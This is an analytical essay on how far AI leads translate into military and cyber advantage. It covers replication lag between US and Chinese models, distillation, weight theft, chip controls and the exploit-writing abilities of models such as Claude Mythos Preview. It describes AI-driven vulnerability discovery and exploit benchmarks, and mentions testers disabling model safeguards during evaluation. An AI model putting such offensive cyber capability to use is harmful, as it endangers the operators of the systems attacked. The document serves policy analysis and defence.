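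80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind the American ones. If that is the replication lag, and the leader takes one month to turn its model into a working tool for breaking into networks, the window is five and a half months. During that time, the rival has no comparable model to find and repair its own weaknesses.

Now suppose the leader uses the same model to design a new fleet of combat drones and needs three years to test, build and field it. The window is 6.5 − 36 months, or minus 29.5 months. By the time the first squadron is ready, the rival has had an equally good model for almost two and a half years, which it could have spent developing jammers, decoys or drones of its own.

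Even when the window is negative, the leader can field the weapon first, because the rival needs time for conversion too. If the rival also takes three years, its drones arrive six and a half months after the leader's. The leader has a monopoly on the drones for that period, although its opponent has had ample time to prepare. If the rival can test, buy and adopt the drones in only two years, it fields them first, despite having started with the worse model.

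A Foreign Affairs essay describes the time before a discovery spreads as Washington's chance to build a lasting advantage. To do so, the essay argues, the government needs a "conversion machine", meaning institutions that can spot important breakthroughs and turn them into security capabilities before rivals do. The call to build these institutions implies that the United States does not have them yet.

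Even a brief lead can be valuable without any attack. In an essay that Kritik Bakış republished as *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan, the former American national security adviser, and Tal Feldman consider a future in which superintelligence is possible but easy to copy. If China were not racing for the frontier, the United States would have a "fleeting unipolar window", which it could use to try to stop others from catching up or to strengthen its own defences and those of its allies. Stronger defences would still be useful after the window closed, but if an attempt to stop others had not succeeded by then, the United States would face a rival with comparable AI and a new grievance.

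### Fast or slow conversion

People who expect fast conversion apply the automated-research argument to every step. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the reasoning in *Against racing to AGI*, though they doubt winning the race would bring complete domination. If AI can do all or most human work, large numbers of AI systems could simultaneously speed up economic growth, technological progress and decision-making, and great economic and technological superiority turns into military superiority. In the ten-year example, AI would then shorten production and training as well as research. Amadori and colleagues report that supporters expect AI to automate key industries and cause an explosion in manufacturing capacity.

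The case for slow conversion comes mostly from history. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread a new technology through their whole economy, and that other countries had often led in inventing it. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the new chemical industry, but the United States did more to spread machine-based manufacturing across trades, helped by its broad supply of ordinary engineers, and became the leading economy.

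Ding and Allan Dafoe extended the argument to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023). They study general-purpose technologies, which have uses across an entire economy, and take electricity as their main case. Such technologies affect military power broadly but after a long delay, and much of the effect comes indirectly, through a more productive civilian industry. Militaries that can draw on a strong industrial base in the technology benefit most. If AI follows this pattern, a lead of some months in the best model will have little effect on who is stronger in the long run.

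Dotterrer reaches a similar conclusion by looking at a shorter timescale. He argues that AI ideas spread so fast that the advantage goes to whoever fields them first. Adapting a general model to a military task takes engineers who know both the technology and the work, and their knowledge does not spread through published papers. The US Army trains officers to do this, but they have had worse promotion prospects than the rest of the force, and many may leave. Dotterrer considers China's military-civil fusion a structural advantage here, though he gives no measurements of how quickly Chinese units receive such systems.

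Several officials and researchers with experience of government distinguish having advanced AI from adopting it. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. He compared a military that fails to absorb AI to someone served a feast with their jaw wired shut. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (2025), treat the race to integrate AI into national security organisations as separate from the race to innovate. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, adds that an AI system as capable as people at most tasks must still do specific, valuable jobs more cheaply than the alternatives, and that turning capability into advantage may sometimes not work at all.

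The historical argument is weaker for AI because AI can do some of the work of its own adoption. People took decades to learn how to redesign factories around electric motors. AI agents can write the software that connects a model to an existing system, draft the documents for its security approval and help train its users. This could shorten the organisational delays that Ding and Dotterrer stress. It would help less at a shipyard or a firing range, at least until robots can do much of the physical work, and it would not make a general accept a doctrine he distrusts. For now, the case that a lead can be converted quickly into an advantage is strong for software but weak for a new fleet or missile force.

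### What the advantage has to achieve

A leader can complete every step through deployment and still not get what it wants. According to CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (2026), by Andrew Lohn, the AI also has to give its owner a specific competitive advantage, and the owner then needs a theory of victory, an account of how that advantage will bring success despite an adversary's efforts to prevent it.

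Lohn examines eight types of competitive advantage, with examples from chess, athletics, finance and elsewhere, and finds that superior AI can be decisive, substantial, negligible or even counterproductive. He expects it to be decisive in some cases, but thinks the adversary's countermeasures and bottlenecks outside AI will limit how many. The lead may also be too small and brief to produce many.

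Lohn sorts theories of victory into six categories, including dominance, denial and cooperation. Under dominance, the stronger side enforces its will on a weaker one that can do little about it. He considers this the main American approach to AI, both among companies and in foreign policy. Denial means preventing an adversary from reaching its goals. Cooperation means seeking gains that both sides can share, for example by spreading the AI supply chain across several partners.

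Military planners draw up similar lists. NSI's *U.S. Military Theories of Victory* summarises work by RAND researchers, who name five ways to win a war with China: dominance, denial, devaluing (making the prize worth less to the enemy), brinkmanship and cost imposition. In their scheme, dominance leaves the opponent physically unable to keep fighting. It is the only one of the five that does not depend on persuading the opponent to stop.

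These theories require very different leads. Dominance requires a near-monopoly that lasts long enough for the leader to establish control, and an opponent that cannot retaliate. Denial can succeed with only superiority. A state that uses better AI to find and sink an invasion fleet has denied the attacker its goal, even if the attacker also has good AI and keeps all its nuclear weapons. Cooperation may need no lead, though a leader has more to offer its partners.

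The United States has also pursued denial earlier in the chain, through export controls on advanced chips and the protection of intellectual property. These measures are meant to lengthen the replication lag, but they do not shorten the leader's own conversion time. Three extra months of lag would extend the network tool's window from five and a half months to eight and a half, but the drone fleet would still be more than two years short of having a window.

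## How quickly rivals match a frontier model

A leader can act alone only until a rival matches its model, which rarely took long in 2026. The best open-weight models came out two to eight months after the first closed model of similar ability, depending on the model and the test. On some hard tasks, particularly cyberattacks, the gap was wider than these averages. A gap between open and closed models is also not quite the same as a gap between two countries.

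### Routes to a comparable model

Developers at about the same level often make the same discovery independently. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Anthropic posted its own refutation that month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. OpenAI's model may have found its proof well before publication, so these dates don't show the exact gap between the two companies, but neither was the only one with this ability for long. Within days of the result becoming public, other researchers posted simpler proofs, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow.

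Rivals that are further behind can learn from published methods. Dotterrer's article for the Modern War Institute says that the basic design of today's language models and the technique of training them on human feedback both spread through open papers. He adds that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a rival that trains an equally good model a year after the leader would need about a third of the computing power, provided it knows of the improvements. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that open publication of code and weights helps Chinese laboratories work close to the frontier despite their shortage of computing power. However, the American leaders have mostly stopped publishing how they train their best models.

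Unpublished knowledge spreads when people change jobs, which is easy between American companies because California does not enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. Fewer people take such knowledge to China. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research on 100 scientists of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much and have fewer chips for experiments. Some of those who returned are prominent, including Yang Zhilin, who heads Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models. But China may not need many returnees. Nearly all of the roughly 200 people credited on DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 had studied at Chinese universities, and almost half had studied only in China.

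Distillation lets a developer learn from a rival's model without knowing how the rival built it. The developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation, and attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), the total would be 400 billion. That is small compared with the more than ten trillion tokens a large model typically processes in pretraining, when it gains its basic abilities, but large for post-training, when it learns particular tasks.

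Distillation can help a developer get more out of a good base model, but the developer still has to train that base model. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the architecture. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi says he thinks distillation from Claude was clearly part of the explanation but nowhere near all of it.

Theft of a model's weights could remove the lag almost at once. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. A thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy a model of that size in a little over six hours. The thief might then adapt it quickly. Within weeks of the leak of Meta's LLaMA model in March 2023, outsiders had trained versions of it to follow instructions and handle images, and had compressed others to run on smaller machines. But the thief would not learn from the weights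 how to train the next model, which the owner would go on to build.

### Chips and fissile material

Nuclear fission has been in textbooks for decades, yet only ten countries have built a bomb, counting South Africa, which later dismantled its weapons. The bomb has not spread further because governments can guard and intercept enriched uranium and plutonium. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. A country that knows exactly how to train a frontier model still needs tens of thousands of advanced chips to train one. It also needs chips to run the model. At one byte per parameter, a single copy of a model the size of Kimi K3 would fill the memory of twenty Nvidia H200 processors.

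Chips are much harder to control than fissile material. Companies sell them by the million, and a developer can use them over the internet without owning them, by renting time in a foreign data centre.

Washington has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but in December 2025 it let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. At the time, eighteen of the world's twenty largest chip clusters mostly used chips of that generation. Dotterrer infers that the American advantage in computing power has eroded significantly, and he expects China's larger electricity supply to help China further. Qian disagrees about electricity. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but its industry uses almost two-thirds of that, and cheap power cannot replace chips and memory that Chinese laboratories do not have. The timing of Chinese releases supports Qian,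 since the developers seem to regard computing power as their main constraint.

### How testers measure the lag

Most estimates compare a new model with older ones and ask which of them it matches. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), did this for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student with an ability *θ* and each task as an exam question with a difficulty *δ*. The probability that the model solves the task is then

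*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*)))

CAISI estimated each model's ability from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, using a scale on which an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were about fourteen times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

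*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers only cyber attack. AISI found that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. It used two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. The other puts the model into simulated computer networks. The main network, The Last Ones, has about twenty machines and requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly twenty hours. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

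The newest comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), is from 3 December 2026. It counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the release of the first public closed model that scored at least as high on an index of general ability.

| Open-weight model | Ability tested | Closed model it matched | Lag at release | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | General | GPT-5 (August 2025) | about 8 months | CAISI |
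| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months | AISI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | General | Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 64 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | General | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 175 days | Raschka |

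The Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, developed GLM-5.2. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI agreed with AISI that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities resembled those of Opus 4.6. CAISI judged the model's general ability to be level with that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months.

The gap may not be steadily closing. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months their research group, Epoch AI, reported in October 2025. The newest release, Ergo, is also much further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

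### Larger gaps on harder tasks

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much the size of the gap depends on the test. The table gives percentage scores.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Public software problems (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
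| Unpublished software test (PortBench) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Writing exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

Every model scores close to full marks on the mathematics and science questions, so those tests can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. The large differences are on PortBench and ExploitBench. CAISI keeps PortBench's tasks private, so developers cannot have trained on them, while ExploitBench is public but very hard.

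ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model must write the most powerful exploit it can, meaning a program that uses the flaw to attack a computer. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target.

AISI and CAISI ran this test on Kimi K3 just after its release in July 2026. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. The gap was wider at the top level, arbitrary code execution, which Kimi K3 achieved on none of the 41 flaws and the leading models achieved on 20 on average (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3's average score was more than two-fifths of theirs, but it would not have helped an attacker who needed full control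 of a target.

The same assessment found a smaller gap on The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, whereas the two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven. The network had no defenders, so completing the attack does not mean that a model could break into a well-protected company. The testers had also switched off some of the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do.

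The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says distillation may explain the model's weakness on exploits. That is plausible because the public American models have safeguards against exploit work, and their outputs would contain few examples of it to train on.

Whatever its cause, the weakness may have lasted only about three months. In October Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. On Moonshot's own test of exploits for recently discovered flaws, the score rose from 33.3 to 90.5 per cent, according to kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The company attributes this to cybersecurity material in the training data and practice on related tasks. The result suggests that a developer can fix a large weakness without training a new base model, but it does not prove that Kimi K3.1 Pro has caught up with the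 American models, because Moonshot's test is not ExploitBench.

The new version also improved on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents on which Kimi K3 had scored 13 per cent. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7 per cent, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (58.2) and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4). Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* placed the new version fourth on the testing firm's general index, with 55 points.

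### What the averages leave out

Developers choose which results to publish, which can make their models look closer to the frontier than they are. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about two months behind, a quarter of CAISI's estimate. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 30 wins over Claude Opus 4.8 among the 35 benchmark results that Moonshot published for Kimi K3. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7 per cent, according to *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (Caixin Global, 2026). A gap in percentage points does not convert into months, and it will always be small on tests where every leading model scores near the maximum.

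Testers are moving to questions that developers have not seen. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the version of its index on which Kimi K3.1 Pro had come fourth with one built mostly on private data. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a single set of tests gives a misleading history of the gap over several years.

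The usual measure of lag also gives the age of the model a rival has matched, not the time the rival will need to match the newest one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although neither it nor the model it had matched had changed. Meanwhile Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 368 on the index Raschka uses, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nobody will know the replication lag for Fable 5.2 until a rival matches it.

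Estimates of the lag from the same index can differ depending on the calculation. Edwards and Emberson estimate an average lag of four months, which corresponds to a capability gap of 8 points. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months.

A country can trail the frontier by less than its open-weight models do. Moonshot was running Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers before it published the weights, and it removed cybersecurity data from the training of the public version. That version scored 81.0 per cent on the exploit test, almost ten points lower than the original. If the Chinese government wanted the stronger version, Moonshot could presumably supply it. Alibaba offers some of its models only through its own servers, so they do not appear in open-weight comparisons.

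Other differences suggest the opposite. Not every open-weight model is Chinese, and a developer without enough chips can run fewer copies of its model than an American company can. Epoch AI finds that China as a whole has lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. These figures exclude unreleased models on both sides.

A lower price can partly make up for a lag. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. For work that a machine can check, a rival could afford more than forty attempts for the price of one by the more expensive model. That helps only if the cheaper model can sometimes succeed.

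### What could lengthen the lag

American companies and the government are trying to stop distillation. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported that month. In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters. Laboratories everywhere do use it, and it is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict its use to build competing models. One American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

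Technical safeguards seem to have some effect. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because of better defences against distillation, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing, smaller model.

A developer can restrict who may use its best model, or keep it internal, so that rivals cannot query it to distil it. But the developer gives up sales, and rivals can still use their own chips and published methods.

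Tighter chip controls would probably have a larger effect on future models. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for some overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Some operators that already do so must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). fraza.ua's *США обмежують доступ китайських компаній до обчислювальних потужностей для ШІ* reports that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which Washington regards as possible routes around its controls.

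Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that action against distillation would hurt Chinese developers sooner than limits on computing power, because it affects post-training, while the limits would mainly affect the pretraining of new flagships. But the limits may slow post-training too. Qian cites an estimate that post-training will account for 55 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing by late 2026, up from about 5 per cent in early 2024. If Chinese developers shift their computing the same way, a shortage of chips will also slow their updates between flagships.

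Moonshot rents most of its computing power and prefers overseas suppliers. It expects that losing them all would lengthen the interval between its major releases from six months to a year or more, which could delay Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027. If a developer is three months behind on the day of each release and releases nothing in between, a six-month interval lets its lag grow from three months to nine, for an average of six. With a one-year interval, the average is nine, so an American leader would gain three months of replication lag on average.

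The gain would be smaller if China found other chips. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its processors. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge calls 2027 a critical year for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

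China could also limit what its own developers publish. Its export rules ban some technology transfers, require licences for others and require companies to register contracts for the rest. If Beijing used such rules to hold back model weights, countries and companies that rely on free Chinese models would fall further behind. China's lag behind the United States would not shrink, and it might grow if Chinese laboratories could no longer build on one another's work.

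## Whether cyber operations could stay one-sided

A lead of a few months might be long enough to exploit through hacking, because software can be used without first building factories or training troops. The closest test so far has been Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which for about two months in the spring of 2026 was better than any other known model at finding and exploiting software flaws.

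### How long Mythos Preview was alone

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026. By then the model had found thousands of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. One had existed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Goldstein, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, reports that Anthropic engineers with no security training could ask the model in the evening for a way into a system and have a working one by morning.

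Anthropic gave access to the model only to selected organisations, so that they could repair important software before anyone else had a comparable tool. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 further organisations, with up to $100 million in free use. On 2 June the company added about 150 more, based in over 15 countries. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

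Goldstein cited reports that OpenAI was about six months behind. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, Anthropic itself estimated that open-source developers and foreign programmes would match Mythos Preview within six to 18 months. OpenAI was faster than expected. Mediafax's *Modelul AI care îngrijorează guvernele ajunge în mâinile serviciilor SUA*, a Romanian account of a *Financial Times* report, says the company had released a model with similar capabilities by June. That may overstate the similarity, since GPT-5.5 scored well below Mythos Preview on CAISI's exploit test.

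Chinese developers took longer. Kimi K3, released in July, never gained full control of its target on the same test, and Moonshot did not report a large improvement until October. Anthropic therefore had something like a monopoly for two months, while US developers were clearly ahead of China's public models for at least three months and probably six. Nobody outside the Chinese government knows what its hackers were using.

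### Who could have attacked with it

Finding a flaw to repair it is much the same work as finding one to exploit, so anyone with access to Mythos Preview could in principle have used it to attack. Few of the private partners had a reason to attack, and doing so would have been a crime. The US government had the motive and the legal authority, but its access was uneven. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, was using the model by 21 April. CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian networks, had received a briefing but had no access.

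In June the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the NSA to adapt its Mythos model for offensive operations. The technology site TechSpot notes that it was unclear whether the engineers were helping with live operations, or whether the agency had used the model in any. The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic did not cover this work, according to *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* in The Decoder. The public evidence therefore supports the claim that the NSA has access to the model and is preparing to use it offensively, but not that it has used it in any particular attack.

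The US government also showed that it could cut off everyone else's access to the model. Anthropic released two successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June (the date comes from the unofficial website mythos.one). Anthropic said the government then issued an export control directive to suspend all access to both. The company had a newer public model by September, but the directive suggests that a government can take control of a company's lead faster than the Pentagon dispute implied.

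### Why a hacking lead wears out

Using a software flaw in one attack often makes it useless for later ones. After an attack that does visible damage, investigators work out how the intruder got in, the software's maker issues a repair, and everybody who runs the program can install it. As an invented example, suppose that a quiet intrusion has a 2 per cent chance of exposing the flaw behind it and an open attack has an 80 per cent chance. A flaw lasts for 1/*p* uses on average, where *p* is the chance of exposure per use, so each flaw would last for 50 quiet intrusions or 1.25 open attacks, and a stock of 100 flaws would last for about 5,000 intrusions or 125 attacks. A better model could find new flaws to replace the lost ones, but this gets harder once the rival's defenders have a comparable model and look for the same flaws.

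A leader that expects its advantage to last six months will be in a hurry, and haste makes the problem worse. In *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022), the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer describes a trilemma in which hackers who try to gain speed, intensity or control usually lose some of the other two. Maschmeyer concludes that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and more urgent.

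The major powers also run much of the same software. The flaws that Anthropic has reported include some in the Linux operating system and in OpenSSL, which encrypts web traffic around the world. Once a volunteer fixes one of these flaws, an American bank and a Chinese ministry can both download the fix for free. Each repair that results from Project Glasswing may therefore close off a way for the NSA to break into foreign systems. The Cipher Brief (2026) expects widespread scanning to close flaws that intelligence agencies have secretly used for years, cutting off some of their sources.

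The leader could keep its discoveries secret instead, but then its own networks stay exposed. A US official said that Mythos found weaknesses in classified American systems during a government test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). A rival whose model reached the same level could find them too. The leader could avoid this problem by looking for flaws in programs that only the rival uses. This is probably the best prospect for a one-sided stock of cyber weapons, but its scope is limited, because even Kylin, the operating system that Beijing promotes for government computers, is built on Linux, which is also widely used in the US.

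A secret stock of hacking tools can also leak. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools that the NSA had developed. Within months, North Korea used them in the WannaCry attack and Russia used them in NotPetya, which did about $10 billion of damage. Microsoft had already released a patch for the main flaw the tools exploited, but many organisations had not installed it. Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, but it also reached companies in Russia, including the state oil company Rosneft.

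### Answering without an equal model

China does not need a model like Mythos to respond to an attack made with one, because its hackers are already inside American networks. In Pentagon testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, Sutton (2026) described two Chinese state-sponsored groups, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, whose operations would let China disrupt military logistics and delay deployments in a conflict. The groups have kept their access even after being discovered. Ferren, Segal and Doshi, in *The Cyber Gap*, report that China keeps dormant access to American water, energy, telecommunications and transport systems. American operations have disrupted individual Chinese campaigns without seriously reducing Beijing's ability to mount more.

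This puts the United States in a difficult position even though it has the better AI. Ferren and colleagues estimate its lead at only months, while the Chinese access took years to build.

Weaker states have retaliated too. After the United States and Israel sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, Iranian hackers flooded the websites of American banks with traffic. When the United States attacked Iran in 2026, hackers aligned with the Iranian state reportedly compromised American critical infrastructure, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short*. The bank attacks were more a nuisance than a disaster, and Iran has nothing like China's access. The state leading in AI might reasonably accept such retaliation from Iran, but it would have much more to fear from China.

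### The case for a lasting gain

None of this helps a victim who doesn't know that someone has broken in. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, said in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* that success depends on whether attackers exploit a flaw before defenders repair it. If only the attackers know about the flaw, he said, "it's pretty open season".

Even when defenders know about a flaw, repair is slow. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public record of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, and on 2 November it showed the following.

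| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Repaired by the maintainers | 629 |

The 5,087 reports include 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers without the outside check. Only about 12 per cent of the reported flaws had been fixed, leaving 4,458 unfixed. The backlog seems to be growing, since in September the security firm VulnCheck counted 2,736 disclosed flaws and 202 fixes, a difference of 2,534, although its method of counting may not match Anthropic's. Anthropic describes independent human checking as the slowest step, and most of the candidates have not yet been checked. A published fix may also help attackers, who can study it to learn how to break into machines that have not yet installed it.

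The ledger somewhat understates the speed of repair, because many of the reports were recent and the industry's convention allows 90 days before a flaw becomes public. The flaws also vary greatly in their usefulness to a spy. Still, a government that had such a list to itself for six months would not run out of ways to break into systems.

Intruders who set up another way back in can also keep their access after defenders repair the original flaw. Volt Typhoon is evidence of this as well as of China's ability to retaliate. Sulmeyer thinks AI may help attackers most with staying hidden, because a model can learn a network's normal activity and adapt to it. He expects less improvement in what attackers can do once they reach their target.

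It is harder to say whether the leader would keep such access once the rival has its own next model. *Deception and Detection*, an article in *International Security*, argues that defenders have more to gain from automation than attackers, who depend on creative deception. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* expects AI to favor attackers in the short term and defenders in the long term. If they are right, the rival will eventually find some of what the leader planted, but the leader could read the rival's plans for months or years before then.

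### The atomic bomb comparison

The War on the Rocks essay calls Mythos "Anthropic's nuclear moment". It acknowledges that no software flaw has killed people on the scale of a nuclear weapon, but bases the comparison on a new power to coerce and a weapon that its makers may be unable to control. Mythos turned known vulnerabilities into working exploits 72.4 per cent of the time, while earlier Anthropic models rarely succeeded. The essay predicts that criminals and amateurs will have the same power before defenders can repair their systems.

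James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, calls it "sloppy thinking to equate AI with nuclear weapons". He says that the United States, China, Russia and a few others employ thousands of skilled hackers and so have probably had abilities comparable to Mythos's for years, and that Mythos mainly lowers the cost for them. He offers no direct evidence, and agencies do not publish what they can do, but China's record of breaking into American networks makes the claim believable.

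Lewis also expects the largest gains to go to criminals and states that lack skilled hackers, so the two sides agree on more than their language suggests. If they are right, the comparison with the atomic monopoly fails at the point that matters most for a leading power. The United States could have had the only model of this kind and still have had superiority in hacking rather than a monopoly, because China could reach many of the same targets with human hackers.

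Demonstrating a software flaw can also weaken it as a threat, which was not true of the bomb. The United States could bomb Hiroshima and still have the same weapon the next day, but a government that proves it can switch off a particular power station shows the owner where to look for the flaw. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser who now advises Anthropic, told ChinaTalk that owning such a model might have some deterrent value, but that a government planning to use it for attack would want to keep it secret. He expects it to be most useful for spying and for gaining access to networks in advance. Hacking may have small enough downsides for the attacker to meet Sechser and Fuhrmann's conditions for an effective threat, but the need for secrecy removes much of its value as a threat.

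### Whether constant contact is stabilising

American strategy assumes that endless hacking and counter-hacking can become stable. Since 2018 US Cyber Command has followed a policy of persistent engagement, continuously contesting adversaries online instead of waiting for a major attack. Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett supplied much of the theory. In The National Interest's *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative*, they argue that a state becomes secure by holding the initiative, exploiting others' weaknesses while anticipating attacks on its own. According to a review of their book in War on the Rocks, they expect each side to take limited gains, the victim to repair its systems, and both to develop a tacit understanding of what is acceptable.

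Healey and Snyder (2026) disputed this in September in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, published in the online journal *Lawfare*. They accept that disrupting adversaries may hurt them, but doubt that more military hacking will produce long-term stability. The three theorists, Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett (2026), replied in October in *A Rejoinder to Healey and Snyder*. They welcome criticism that makes the theory more precise and point to its influence on many countries' cyber strategies, but that influence is weak evidence that the policy reduces tensions.

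War on the Rocks' *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation* (2025) borrows an idea from control engineering to describe how some conditions dampen each round of a conflict and others amplify it. If every reply is 80 per cent as severe as the act before it, the tenth reply is about a tenth as severe as the original act, whereas at 120 per cent it is about six times as severe.

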